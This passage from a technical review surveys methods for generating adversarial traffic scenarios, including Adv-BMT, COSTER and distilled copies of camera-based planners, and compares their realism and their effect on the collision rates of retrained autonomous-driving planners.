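CAT needs recordings that already have a suitable attacker near the ego vehicle. Where there isn't one, a researcher can move a recorded vehicle or add a new one. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and COSTER, the method in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026), both add a vehicle. Both methods choose the collision first, then work backwards in time to find where the added vehicle started.

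### Keeping, moving or adding a vehicle

The probability of a traffic scene is the product of two factors:

p(scene) = p(start) × p(movement | start).

Bicycle models and traffic priors limit how the attacking vehicle can move from its starting position. If that position comes from a recording, as in STRIVE, it doesn't need to be checked because the arrangement of vehicles occurred in real traffic.

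The drawback of keeping the recorded starts is that few recordings are usable. Kim and Choi found that CAT and SEAL, which keep them, could each generate a collision from about 9% of Waymo recordings, compared with 61% for Adv-BMT and 74% for COSTER.

Changing where a recorded vehicle starts gives the search more options. AdvSim shifts the vehicle by a few metres, while *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) restarts it anywhere on the connected road surface from which it can reach the ego vehicle's path in time. *CriticalScenes* found a feasible path in 979 of 1,060 attempts, and its moving attackers drove at 15–30 km/h. "Feasible" here describes the path, not the starting point. Moving a vehicle can also make the rest of the scene odd. For example, a car that had stopped behind it now stops for no reason.

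Adding a vehicle to a recorded scene leaves the other vehicles in place, but their drivers chose their speeds and gaps without it. If a researcher adds a slow van 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, the human driver would probably have slowed down before getting that close, so the ego vehicle's recorded speed no longer fits the scene.

On the other hand, a lane that was empty for nine seconds could easily have had a van in it. An arrangement's absence from the recording is weak evidence that it couldn't occur. Adding vehicles is therefore a reasonable way to test a planner, but their starting positions need their own realism check.

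### How Adv-BMT works backwards from a collision

Adv-BMT builds an attack in four steps:

1. Pick a random collision time, between one second into the nine-second scene and its end.
2. Pick a random heading for the new vehicle and place it so that its outline overlaps the ego vehicle's. Set its speed to the ego vehicle's speed plus a random offset.
3. Predict the new vehicle's movement backwards in half-second steps, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements.
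4. Reject the result if the vehicle hardly moves or turns too sharply.

The predictor is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. At each step it chooses from 1,089 combinations of acceleration a (up to 10 m/s² in either direction) and turning rate ω (up to 90 degrees a second). The previous state follows from a simplified bicycle model run in reverse:

- v_t = v_{t+1} − a Δt
- θ_t = θ_{t+1} − ω Δt
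- x_t = x_{t+1} − v̄ cos(θ̄) Δt
- y_t = y_{t+1} − v̄ sin(θ̄) Δt

Here v̄ and θ̄ are the average speed and heading over the step. The network learns from ordinary Waymo recordings, so it needs no crash data. Adv-BMT also needs no adversarial objective to steer the attacker towards the ego vehicle, although the researchers still decide which collisions to sample.

Adv-BMT's limit on turning is very loose. It rejects a path only if the curvature exceeds 0.8 per metre (a turning radius of 1.25 metres), while Waymax's limit is 0.3 per metre.

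### A side collision traced back four seconds

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at a steady 10 m/s on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Another lane runs in the same direction on its left, and the lane centres are 3.5 metres apart. At impact, a van's centre is 2.3 metres left of the centre of the ego vehicle's lane. The van is travelling at 12 m/s and points 8.4 degrees to the right. If both vehicles are 2 metres wide and the van is 5 metres long, its front corner just touches the ego vehicle's side.

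Suppose the network chooses an acceleration of 1.25 m/s² and a right turn of 0.098 radians a second for the last three steps. Half a second before impact, the van's speed was 12 − 1.25 × 0.5 = 11.4 m/s, and it pointed 5.6 degrees to the right. Between then and the impact it moved 5.8 metres forwards and 0.7 metres sideways. If it drove straight at constant speed before the turn, the full rollout is:

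| Time before impact | Speed | Heading | Distance left of ego lane centre | Distance back along the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12.0 m/s | 8.4° right | 2.30 m | 0 m |
| 0.5 s | 11.4 m/s | 5.6° right | 3.02 m | 5.8 m |
| 1.0 s | 10.8 m/s | 2.8° right | 3.42 m | 11.3 m |
| 1.5 s | 10.1 m/s | Straight | 3.55 m | 16.5 m |
| 4.0 s | 10.1 m/s | Straight | 3.55 m | 41.8 m |

The van starts in the left lane, 5 centimetres from its centre and pointing along it, at a legal speed of 36 km/h.

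Other choices lead to worse starts. If the van had braked at 5 m/s² for the last 1.5 seconds, it would have started at 19.5 m/s, or 70 km/h, and Adv-BMT's rejection rules don't include the speed limit. A random heading can be worse. If the van hits the ego vehicle at a right angle after driving straight at 12 m/s, it was 12 metres to the left one second earlier, probably on the pavement or inside a building unless there is a side road.

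### Adv-BMT's results

Liu and colleagues compared Adv-BMT with three other methods on 500 Waymo scenes. For this test they made Adv-BMT control a vehicle that was already nearby, as the other methods do, so the results aren't a direct test of adding a new vehicle. The last two columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the recorded distributions, so lower is better.

| Method | Hit ego vehicle | Hit a bystander | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
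|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 47.0% | 27.1% | 0.137 | 0.480 |
| SEAL | 58.2% | 26.1% | 0.239 | 0.561 |
| STRIVE | 53.4% | 35.8% | 0.117 | 0.432 |
| Adv-BMT | 100% | 39.1% | 0.142 | 0.435 |
| Adv-BMT with reacting traffic | 99.7% | 37.3% | 0.188 | 0.534 |

The success rate is 100% because every attack begins with a collision on the ego vehicle's recorded path. A reactive planner might avoid many of these collisions.

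Adv-BMT also had the highest rate of collisions with other vehicles, and its rejection rules don't exclude them. Letting the surrounding traffic react to the attacker barely reduced them and made speeds and accelerations less realistic. STRIVE matched the recorded speeds and accelerations slightly better than Adv-BMT did, and CAT matched the speeds slightly better.

Adv-BMT takes 1.02 seconds per scenario, compared with 9.53 for STRIVE. The paper's appendix gives 0.74 seconds for Adv-BMT, which would make it about as fast as CAT at 0.80. Zhang and colleagues measured 153 seconds for STRIVE, so these times depend heavily on the set-up.

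The backward predictions are less reliable than forward ones. They are about as smooth, but they more often leave the road or collide. Liu and colleagues scored both on 400 recorded scenes with Waymo's realism test, where higher is better. Forward prediction scored 0.93 for staying on the road and 0.95 for avoiding collisions, while backward prediction scored 0.56 and 0.52. The scores for speed, acceleration and turning were almost the same in both directions, at 0.46 and 0.45.

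### How COSTER chooses the collision

Kim and Choi argue that random placement makes this problem worse. Ordinary traffic data rarely includes a van standing across a lane, so a network trained on it has little basis for predicting how the van got there. Many of the resulting trajectories are implausible, and the method has to filter them out.

COSTER instead uses a traffic model to choose a "collision snapshot", which specifies when the vehicles touch and the state of each one. It works as follows:

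1. Divide the road into small regions along the lanes. For each region and time step, predict how likely it is to contain a vehicle, and the vehicle's probable position, velocity and size.
2. Average the predicted velocity distributions for the regions around the ego vehicle, and calculate their entropy, H = −Σ p log p. Choose the time with the highest entropy.
3. At that time, choose the nearby region most likely to contain a vehicle. Draw a heading, velocity and size from the model's predictions.
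4. Slide the new vehicle towards the ego vehicle, without rotating it, until they touch.
5. Generate many possible histories backwards from this snapshot, and keep a few that represent the main alternatives.

Entropy is high when the model spreads probability across many different velocities. If it assigns all the probability to nearby vehicles travelling at 10 m/s, the entropy is zero. If 0, 5, 10 and 15 m/s are equally likely, it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The rule therefore favours moments when vehicles are moving at different speeds, such as when one lane queues beside a moving one. Kim and Choi acknowledge that it may miss dangerous moments with low entropy. An example could be when a van drifts out of its lane on a free-flowing motorway.

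The backward model is a conditional variational autoencoder, like STRIVE's, but it updates its information about surrounding vehicles at every step. COSTER then replaces each movement with the closest one from a list of recorded movements.

The snapshot is still somewhat artificial, because step 4 moves the new vehicle away from where the traffic model predicts a vehicle would normally be. Ordinary recordings contain hardly any vehicles in contact, so the backward model starts from an unusual state, though a much less unusual one than a van at a random angle.

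### Which part of COSTER makes the difference

Kim and Choi also tested two hybrids, each combining one method's choice of collision with the other's backward model. The last column is the standard deviation of the contact point's direction from the ego vehicle, so a higher value means more varied collisions.

| Collision chosen by | Backward model | Attackers leaving the road | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence | Spread of contact points |
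|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BMT | Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 0.239 | 0.302 | 29.9° |
| COSTER | Adv-BMT | 19.4% | 0.244 | 0.286 | 84.1° |
| Adv-BMT | COSTER | 51.8% | 0.245 | 0.115 | 31.6° |
| COSTER | COSTER | 10.2% | 0.249 | 0.098 | 86.2° |

This is good evidence for Kim and Choi's objection. Changing only the choice of collision cuts departures from the road by 43 percentage points, while changing only the backward model cuts them by about 10. The backward model accounts for most of the improvement in acceleration, perhaps because COSTER replaces each movement with a recorded one. Neither change makes speeds more realistic.

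CAT's attackers left the road in 12.3% of cases, only slightly more than COSTER's. COSTER's main advantage over methods that start the attacker at its recorded position is that it works in many more scenes.

The comparison may be unfair to Adv-BMT because Kim and Choi describe its collision time as fixed, while Liu and colleagues sample it at random. If Kim and Choi tested a version with a fixed time, they may have underestimated the variety of its collisions. But COSTER's spread was 70.2 degrees with random collision times and 73.3 degrees when every collision happened at the last time step, so timing probably explains only a small part of the gap.

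Kim and Choi also had both backward models reconstruct the past five seconds of real vehicles' movements. COSTER's reconstructed starting positions were on average 1.97 metres from the true ones, and Adv-BMT's were 2.19 metres away. An error of this size matters little along the road, but a sideways error could put a vehicle in the wrong lane.

*RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which searches forwards in time, gives further evidence that the start matters. It adds a vehicle 8–18 metres from the ego vehicle and scores possible starts by how well they fit the road, the direction of traffic and the speeds of nearby vehicles. An attempt counted as valid if the attacker hit the ego vehicle on its recorded path without leaving the road or hitting anyone else, and the ego vehicle could have escaped. In 150 attempts, 69.3% were valid with the highest-scoring starts, compared with 52.7%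 with starts chosen at random from the same list.

RiskStage's check for an escape is valuable because neither Adv-BMT nor COSTER reports whether its collisions were avoidable. But the score doesn't guarantee that the vehicles are arranged naturally, since RiskStage requires a gap of only 20 centimetres between the new vehicle and surrounding traffic.

### Whether training on added vehicles helps

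Liu and colleagues report that training with Adv-BMT reduces collisions by 20% in relative terms. In ordinary scenes, policies trained on its attacks crashed in 11% of drives, compared with 12% for SEAL, 13% for STRIVE, and 14% for both CAT and training without attacks. When the researchers generated new attacks throughout training, the crash rate was 9% with Adv-BMT and 10% with CAT.

Kim and Choi found that Adv-BMT made policies worse. They tested policies in ordinary scenes and in the most dangerous fifth of recorded scenes. A route counted as completed only if the car neither crashed nor left the road.

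| Training attacks | Completed, ordinary | Crashed, ordinary | Completed, dangerous | Crashed, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 30% | 32% |
| CAT | 67% | 18% | 29% | 33% |
| SEAL | 69% | 16% | 35% | 27% |
| Adv-BMT | 64% | 20% | 26% | 38% |
| COSTER, one history per snapshot | 71% | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| COSTER, five histories per snapshot | 73% | 15% | 41% | 22% |

Kim and Choi report 31% fewer crashes in the dangerous scenes with five histories per snapshot, and 25% fewer with one.

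The two groups disagree about Adv-BMT even though they used the same simulator and similar training settings. Liu and colleagues mixed the attacks with an equal number of ordinary scenes, while Kim and Choi describe training on 1,000 generated scenes. A policy trained mostly on implausible attacks may learn less about normal driving, but neither group tested this explanation.

Moving recorded vehicles can also produce useful training data. After Theocharous and colleagues trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, on scenes made this way, its collision rate on a separate closed-loop benchmark fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The drop may overstate the benefit, because they chose the version of the planner that did best in closed loop. A second planner, UniAD, improved only modestly.

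### What the realism measures miss

Most of these realism measures describe the attacker's movement. Divergence in speed or acceleration shows when traffic is generally too fast or too jerky, and the off-road rate shows when paths don't fit the map. None of them shows whether the vehicles form a realistic combination.

In the worked example, the van's own trajectory is smooth, legal and in its lane. But suppose the recording has a car in the same lane, 3 metres behind the van's rear bumper and travelling at 13 m/s. That arrangement is unlikely in traffic, and because the car only repeats its recorded movement, it hits the van after about a second. A count of collisions with bystanders would include this one. If the car travelled at the same speed as the van, they would not collide, and the measures would not detect the 3-metre gap.

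Divergence also doesn't depend on which vehicle has which speed. Swapping the speeds of a car in a queue and a car on an open road would leave the overall distribution unchanged, so the divergence would still be zero.

Researchers who generate whole traffic scenes have measures for the starting arrangement. Rahmani and colleagues treat placing vehicles and predicting their movement as separate tasks. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) compares generated and real vehicles by speed, distance to their neighbours, and distance and angle from the lane centre. It compares each property separately across 50,000 scenes, so it can miss an odd combination in one scene. It also counts overlapping vehicles, and its best model still had a collision rate of 4.8% at the start of Waymo scenes.

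COSTER's placement test has a similar weakness. Kim and Choi used maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare predicted vehicle states with real ones. COSTER scored best on every property. But for speed, a baseline that always predicted the average scored 0.156, better than two established traffic models at 0.170 and 0.229. The test also covers only the model's predictions for ordinary vehicles, not the attackers that COSTER slides into contact or the starts it reconstructs for them.

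Those starting states would also be hard to compare with the output of ordinary scene generators. *SceneStreamer* (2025) treats methods that use future trajectories to choose starting states as not comparable with methods that don't, and time-reversed methods depend on a future collision.

Simple methods can score well even on a broad measure of realism. Entrants in Waymo's *Scenario Generation* challenge must generate both the starting states and the movement of a scene's traffic. *SHRED* (2025), a simple set of rules, came third with a score of 0.624 out of a theoretical maximum of 0.692. Either simple rules produce very realistic traffic, or the score misses much of what makes traffic realistic.

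A more direct test would check how likely the attacker's start is, given the other vehicles in that scene. Rahmani and colleagues describe a model, SceneGen, that places vehicles one at a time, taking the ego vehicle and the map into account. A researcher could use such a model to compare the added van with real vehicles in similar positions. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kim and Choi report this comparison or ask human drivers to judge the starts.

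## Attacking a camera-based planner through a distilled copy

Most of the attacks described so far target planners that receive the exact positions of nearby vehicles. Many end-to-end planners receive only video from cameras around the car, so testing a proposed movement on them requires first turning it into realistic video. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, published in October 2026, Khaled Seyam and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz avoid generating video during the search. They build a copy of the planner that reads positions instead of images, search for attacks on the copy, and use the results to retrain the original.

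### Why video makes the search expensive

KING leaves the ego vehicle's reaction out of its gradient. Including that reaction for a camera-based planner would require backpropagating through the video renderer, which is a large neural network.

Even without that gradient, a search has to simulate a drive in every round. CARLA's graphics engine is fast enough for KING to do this. The renderer that Seyam and colleagues used takes about 1.4 GPU-hours to produce one 5.4-second clip from six cameras. An attack needs about 60 renders, so a black-box search with the real planner would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours to produce 50 scenes. Searching on a copy took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, plus 70 to render the 50 results.

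The method has four stages:

1. Distil the planner into a differentiable copy that reads positions.
2. Steer another vehicle to make the copy crash.
3. Compute an escape for the ego vehicle, and discard the attack if there is none.
4. Render the remaining scenes and fine-tune the original planner on them.

The copy has perfect information about other vehicles, so it can't reproduce crashes caused by the planner failing to detect something. Seyam and colleagues therefore had to check how often such crashes happen.

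### Most crashes happen with the danger in view

They ran the check on a closed-loop benchmark from Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*. Its renderer learns the appearance of a street from a recorded nuScenes drive and can show it from nearby positions. The planner outputs a path, a bicycle model moves the car along it, and the renderer produces the next images. Each test puts one vehicle on a collision course, with about four seconds to impact:

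- In stationary tests, the vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane.
- In frontal tests, it approaches in that lane, so the ego vehicle has to steer away because braking alone can't prevent the crash.
- In side tests, it crosses the ego vehicle's path.

A run without a collision scores 5. Otherwise the score is

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r),

where v_i is the impact speed and v_r is the impact speed if the ego vehicle does nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore earns 2 points.

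Ljungbergh and colleagues had already found that planners could detect a vehicle and still hit it. When the car followed the raw plans from the camera-based planners UniAD and VAD, it crashed in 88% and 96% of stationary tests, respectively. When it instead followed a simple rule to brake for any object that the same planners detected less than two seconds ahead, it crashed in only 6–10% of these tests. With this rule, it still crashed in every frontal and side test.

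Seyam and colleagues measured this for DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates its trajectory with a diffusion model. They counted the other vehicle as detected if DiffusionDrive's own detections included it at least half of the time (a recall of at least 0.5) while it was 5–35 metres away.

| | Crashed | Avoided a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle detected | 27.8% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle missed | 1.2% | 5.7% |

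DiffusionDrive had therefore detected the vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive, another camera-based planner, had done so in 95.8%. Raising the recall threshold from 50% to 70% lowers the figures only to 89.3% for DiffusionDrive and 92.5% for SparseDrive.

Some of these detections could still have come too late. If an oncoming van closes at 20 m/s and the planner detects it only in the second half of the 5–35 metre range, the first detection comes at 20 metres, which leaves one second to steer clear. The run still counts as a planning failure. This probably explains only a few cases, because DiffusionDrive's average recall was already 84% beyond 15 metres.

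The benchmark also makes detection fairly easy. It has no rain, its targets include no pedestrians, and Ljungbergh and colleagues chose target vehicles that the renderer could show clearly. Perception errors may cause a larger share of crashes in worse conditions.

"Planning failure" here also includes wrong predictions. In *Challenger*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed crashes by UniAD and SparseDrive and found two kinds. In some, the planner failed to foresee a cut-in. In others, it predicted the other vehicle's movement reasonably well but still planned a path into that vehicle. The 95.9% figure doesn't separate the two kinds.

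### Building the copy

Planners such as DiffusionDrive have a perception network, which turns images into a set of numerical features, and a planning head, which turns those features into a trajectory. The copy keeps the planning head unchanged and replaces the perception network with a small adapter:

π̂(b) = f_head(A_θ(b))

Here b is the true state of the scene, including other road users' positions and recent movements, the lanes, the ego vehicle's motion and the navigation command. A_θ is the adapter and f_head is the planning head. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, compared with 86 million for SparseDrive and 92 million for DiffusionDrive.

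To train the adapter, Seyam and colleagues ran the real planner on nuScenes recordings and saved its features c and trajectories τ. The adapter then learned to minimise

λ_f ‖A_θ(b) − c‖² + λ_t ‖π̂(b) − τ‖².

The first term makes the adapter's features match those from the cameras, and the second makes the resulting plan match the real one. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation.

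STRIVE also uses a surrogate planner, but its surrogate predicts how recorded drivers would react. The distilled copy contains the part of the real planner that makes decisions, so its gradients can help find weaknesses specific to that planner.

On ordinary nuScenes data, the copies' planned positions differed from the real planners' by 0.62 metres for SparseDrive and 0.64 metres for DiffusionDrive. The planners themselves differed from human drivers by about as much. For a search, it matters more whether the copy and the planner crash in the same situations:

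| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Real planner collides, all samples | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Real planner collides when the copy does | 60% | 67% |
| Copy collides when the real planner does | 57% | 54% |

A collision by the copy is a strong sign that the real planner will collide too. But the copy misses nearly half of the real planner's collisions, so the search probably overlooks many weaknesses. These rates are uncertain, because the 5,119 samples contain only about 82 collisions by SparseDrive and 68 by DiffusionDrive.

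For a more direct test, Seyam and colleagues ran the original planners on the rendered scenes from the finished attacks. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50, so about four in ten attacks failed. They kept the failed scenes for training anyway, because the computed escape could still help train the planner to leave more room.

### From an attack to a training scene

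As in KING, the search adjusts the attacker's acceleration and steering using gradients through a bicycle model, but here the gradients also run through the copy. The copy re-plans several times during the drive, so the search accounts for the ego vehicle's reactions. The objective, described earlier, brings both vehicles to the same place at the same time. The search doesn't optimise the attacker's starting position.

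Repeated searches tend to find the same failure, so Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps a grid of different solutions instead of a single best one. They sorted attacks into 25 cells by angle of approach and by the time gap between the two vehicles at the meeting point. Each cell kept the attack that came closest to the ego vehicle.

However, only the closest attack from each grid went into the dataset, which removed most of the variety within a scene. Even so, the final attacks against DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those against SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front.

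#### Computing the escape

A second search holds the attacker's path fixed and looks for a drivable path that keeps the ego vehicle on the road and as far from the attacker as possible. It uses another grid, from braking to accelerating and from left to right. If no path clears the attacker by 4 metres after a one-second reaction delay, the method discards the attack. This removed 15% of the attacks.

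Like STRIVE's escape search, this search can keep scenes that need an emergency manoeuvre, but it has access to the attacker's whole future path. The reaction delay only partly corrects for this.

#### Fine-tuning

Seyam and colleagues rendered 50 attacked scenes for each planner and mixed them with ordinary nuScenes data. They repeated each attacked scene eight times, so that attacks made up about 13.6% of the training samples. They froze the perception network and trained only layers in the planning head, where they had traced the problem in their failure analysis.

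### Closed-loop results

The comparison includes three other ways to make 50 training scenes with the same renderer:

- Recovery scenes move the ego vehicle off its recorded path and teach it to return. There is no attacker.
- Rule-based scenes place a stationary or oncoming vehicle in the ego vehicle's way.
- Challenger-style scenes contain an attacker that passes close to the human driver's path without touching the ego vehicle. The planner learns to copy the human path.

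The results are averages over three training runs. The last two columns show open-loop tests, which count collisions across individual planning samples and therefore give much lower rates.

| Planner | Extra training scenes | NeuroNCAP | Challenger | Ordinary nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | None | 28.0% | 1.00% | 0.094% |
| SparseDrive | Recovery | 23.8% | 0.94% | 0.114% |
| SparseDrive | Rule-based | 17.9% | 0.91% | 0.116% |
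| SparseDrive | Challenger-style | 19.1% | 0.87% | 0.135% |
| SparseDrive | Attacks on its own copy | 12.2% | 0.86% | 0.088% |
| DiffusionDrive | None | 37.5% | 1.67% | 0.079% |
| DiffusionDrive | Recovery | 34.7% | 0.86% | 0.090% |
| DiffusionDrive | Rule-based | 34.3% | 0.78% | 0.095% |
| DiffusionDrive | Challenger-style | 38.8% | 0.63% | 0.080% |
| DiffusionDrive | Attacks on its own copy | 19.2% | 1.02% | 0.071% |

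Training on fifty scenes roughly halved both planners' closed-loop collision rates on NeuroNCAP. This is better evidence of safer driving than a test on old attacks would be, because NeuroNCAP's tests didn't come from the attack search and use different recordings and a different renderer from the training scenes.

Performance in ordinary driving hardly declined. Collision rates on nuScenes fell slightly, though the differences are too small to mean much. The distance between SparseDrive's plans and the human path grew from 0.61 to 0.67 metres.

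For SparseDrive, simple rule-based scenes gave nearly two thirds of the improvement. They also produced a frontal score of 4.13, and Challenger-style scenes produced 4.28, both better than the optimised attacks' 4.01. The optimised attacks had their largest advantage in side tests, where they raised both planners' scores by about 1.5 points. The rule-based scenes contained no crossing vehicles, so adding some would have made the comparison fairer.

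NeuroNCAP also removes all other moving vehicles from the street, so a planner that learns to swerve can't hit a car in the next lane. This makes avoiding the target easier than it would be in traffic. The target follows a fixed path and doesn't brake or steer to avoid the ego vehicle.

#### How much the escape matters

The rule-based scenes used a different method to produce the correct answer, so the main comparison changes two things at once. Seyam and colleagues separated them by training DiffusionDrive on the same rule-based scenes with different answers:

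| Correct answer in rule-based scenes | NeuroNCAP collision rate |
|---|---|
| Path from a diffusion-based expert | 34.3% |
| Always brake as hard as possible | 33.1% |
| Computed escape | 30.8% |

The computed escape accounts for 3.5 points of the 15-point gap between rule-based scenes and the full method, and the optimised attacks account for the other 11.6. Always braking did nearly as well as the computed escape, and the 2.3-point difference could be chance, given how much results varied between training runs. Seyam and colleagues didn't test always braking on their optimised attacks, so it is unclear whether a developer needs the escape search for anything more than rejecting scenes where a crash is unavoidable.

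### Scenes aimed at the wrong planner

If the copy captures weaknesses specific to one planner, training on its attacks should help that planner most. Seyam and colleagues tested this by training each planner on the other's scenes.

| Scenes generated against | SparseDrive's collision rate | DiffusionDrive's collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

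Each planner did best with its own scenes, and on NeuroNCAP's score this held for every training run. The choice of scenes mattered a lot for DiffusionDrive, which got an 18.3-point reduction from its own scenes but only 6.7 points from SparseDrive's. SparseDrive's scenes left it at 30.8%, the same as rule-based scenes with computed escapes.

SparseDrive depended much less on having its own scenes, gaining more than three quarters as much from DiffusionDrive's. With only two planners, we can't tell which pattern is more common. A developer might reasonably start with general scenes, which are easy to produce, and search for targeted ones if the planner doesn't improve enough.

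### When open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree

In the table of main results, the best training method for DiffusionDrive depends on the benchmark. Challenger-style training gave it the lowest collision rate on Challenger but the highest on NeuroNCAP. Training on attacks against its own distilled copy did best on NeuroNCAP but worst of the four kinds of training on Challenger.

To build a scene in Challenger, Xu and colleagues pick a vehicle near the ego vehicle and use a diffusion model to propose trajectories for it. A bicycle model simulates the vehicle following each trajectory, and a score rewards coming close to the ego vehicle without a collision. After five rounds of selecting and altering the best candidates, they keep the scene only if the human driver's path is still safe, then render it as video.

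A planner can therefore always stay safe on Challenger by keeping to the human driver's path, but on NeuroNCAP it will crash if it doesn't react. Training a planner to ignore a vehicle passing close by can improve its results on Challenger without teaching it to react on NeuroNCAP.

Challenger is still useful for exposing failures. Across four camera-based planners, the average open-loop collision rate was about 10 to 27 times higher in Challenger's 156 scenes than in the original nuScenes recordings. VAD's rate rose from 0.26% to 7.05%. When Xu and colleagues re-rendered the ordinary scenes without an attacker, VAD's rate was 0.37%, so artificial-looking video explains little of the increase.

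*CriticalScenes* provides more evidence that open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree. After Theocharous and colleagues retrained UniAD, its open-loop collision rate at three seconds fell from 9.6% to 3.6% in 20 new dangerous scenes, and its average distance from the intended escape fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. But its closed-loop collision rate on NeuroNCAP fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and it crashed slightly more often in frontal and side tests.

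SparseDrive was the planner whose closed-loop collisions fell by nearly half, even though its distance from the intended escape grew from 1.97 to 2.39 metres. One possible reason for the drop is that Theocharous and colleagues added emergency manoeuvres to the fixed list of trajectories that SparseDrive starts planning from. The longer list didn't help by itself, since the collision rate rose from 52.7% to 57.0% before SparseDrive was trained on the new scenes. The team didn't test whether a similar change would help UniAD.

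### Cheaper photorealistic scenes

*Challenger* and *SafeMVDrive* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) both generate new video for each attack. Zhou and colleagues found that video generators have trouble showing realistic crashes, so they generate scenes in which the ego vehicle avoids the crash. Newer methods edit a 3D reconstruction of the recorded street, which they can reuse for several attacks.

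*CriticalScenes* needs about an hour to reconstruct a street, but each additional scenario then takes less than three minutes. Including reconstruction, the average is about 19.5 minutes per accepted scenario. *RiskStage* avoids the slow reconstruction by using a network that converts the camera images directly into a 3D scene made of small coloured blobs, called Gaussians, in about 22 seconds. It also saves time by retouching only the frames in which the inserted vehicle makes a visible difference.

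Xie and colleagues measured the time per valid scenario on one graphics card. The last column gives the share of attackers whose acceleration exceeded 9.43 m/s², a value the researchers took from braking tests.

| Method | Time per valid scenario | Recordings that gave a valid scenario | Attackers above the acceleration limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskStage | 112 s | 79% | 3.3% |
| Challenger | 1,247 s | 55% | 41.9% |
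| SafeMVDrive | 1,487 s | 21% | 2.4% |

Challenger's share is high even though a bicycle model drives its attackers.

At RiskStage's 112 seconds per scenario, 60 renders for each of 50 attacks would take about 93 GPU-hours, compared with the 4,300 that led Seyam and colleagues to build a copy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since RiskStage's images have about a ninth as many pixels and it produces two frames a second instead of 12. Still, a black-box search with the real planner may become practical, though nobody has reported one.

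### How much adversarial data to use

Xie and colleagues found that training mostly on attacks isn't always best, even though it is possible when scenes are easy to generate. They fine-tuned three planners with different proportions of adversarial data, then tested them open-loop on attacked scenes and closed-loop in HUGSIM, another simulator built from recordings. The HUGSIM score combines progress, safety and comfort, and higher is better.

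| Adversarial data | UniAD, open-loop collisions | VAD, open-loop collisions | DiffusionDrive, open-loop collisions | UniAD, closed-loop score | VAD, closed-loop score | DiffusionDrive, closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 21.4% | 19.1% | 0.331 | 0.185 | 0.297 |
| 25% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 17.9% | 0.413 | 0.221 | 0.306 |
| 50% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.348 |
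| 75% | 17.0% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.295 |
| 100% | 16.9% | 19.5% | 16.7% | 0.304 | 0.214 | 0.295 |

All three planners had the fewest open-loop collisions when trained on 100% adversarial data, but they scored best in closed-loop tests with 25% or 50%. At 75%, UniAD scored well below the version trained without attacks.

In open loop, all three planners also collided less often in ordinary scenes with 100% adversarial data than with none. The open-loop results therefore did not predict the weaker closed-loop scores, even though the closed-loop test also used ordinary scenes.

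The best proportion is uncertain because the closed-loop test had only ten scenarios and each planner had one training run per mixture. The mixtures also contained less attack data than their labels suggest. Xie and colleagues filled gaps in the adversarial dataset with ordinary scenes, so only 549 of its 700 training scenes contained an attack, and the mixture labeled "100%" had about 78% attacked scenes.

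Other results also favour limiting the share of attack data in training. KING's planner drove best with 40% attack data, and Seyam and colleagues used much less. Training for longer on the same attacks can also make a planner drive worse. In *CriticalScenes*, SparseDrive's closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five passes through the data and then declined. A developer should therefore use a closed-loop test to choose both the mixture and the stopping point, and a separate closed-loop test to measure the final result.

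### Comparing results across studies

SparseDrive's 12.2% after training on targeted attacks is hard to compare with its 28.2% after training on *CriticalScenes*, because the reported results for the original planner differ widely. Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%, while Theocharous and colleagues measured 52.7%. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) reports 93.9% for SparseDrive on the same benchmark.

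The last figure comes from a test without post-processing, a step that adjusts the planned path to avoid detected objects. *SparseDrive* (2024) describes its own step, which rescores candidate paths to reduce collisions. Differences in how the groups used such steps might explain part of the gap, but none of the groups confirms this. Only the change within each study reliably measures what training achieved.

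There is also a little evidence from a full-size car. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) inserted road users into reconstructed scenes and used them to retrain ReCogDrive, a planner built on a model that processes both images and language. When a pedestrian emerged from behind an obstruction, the retrained planner passed safely in four of five attempts, compared with one of five before, without extra training on real roads. If the retraining had made no difference, a split at least this favourable would still occur about one time in ten.
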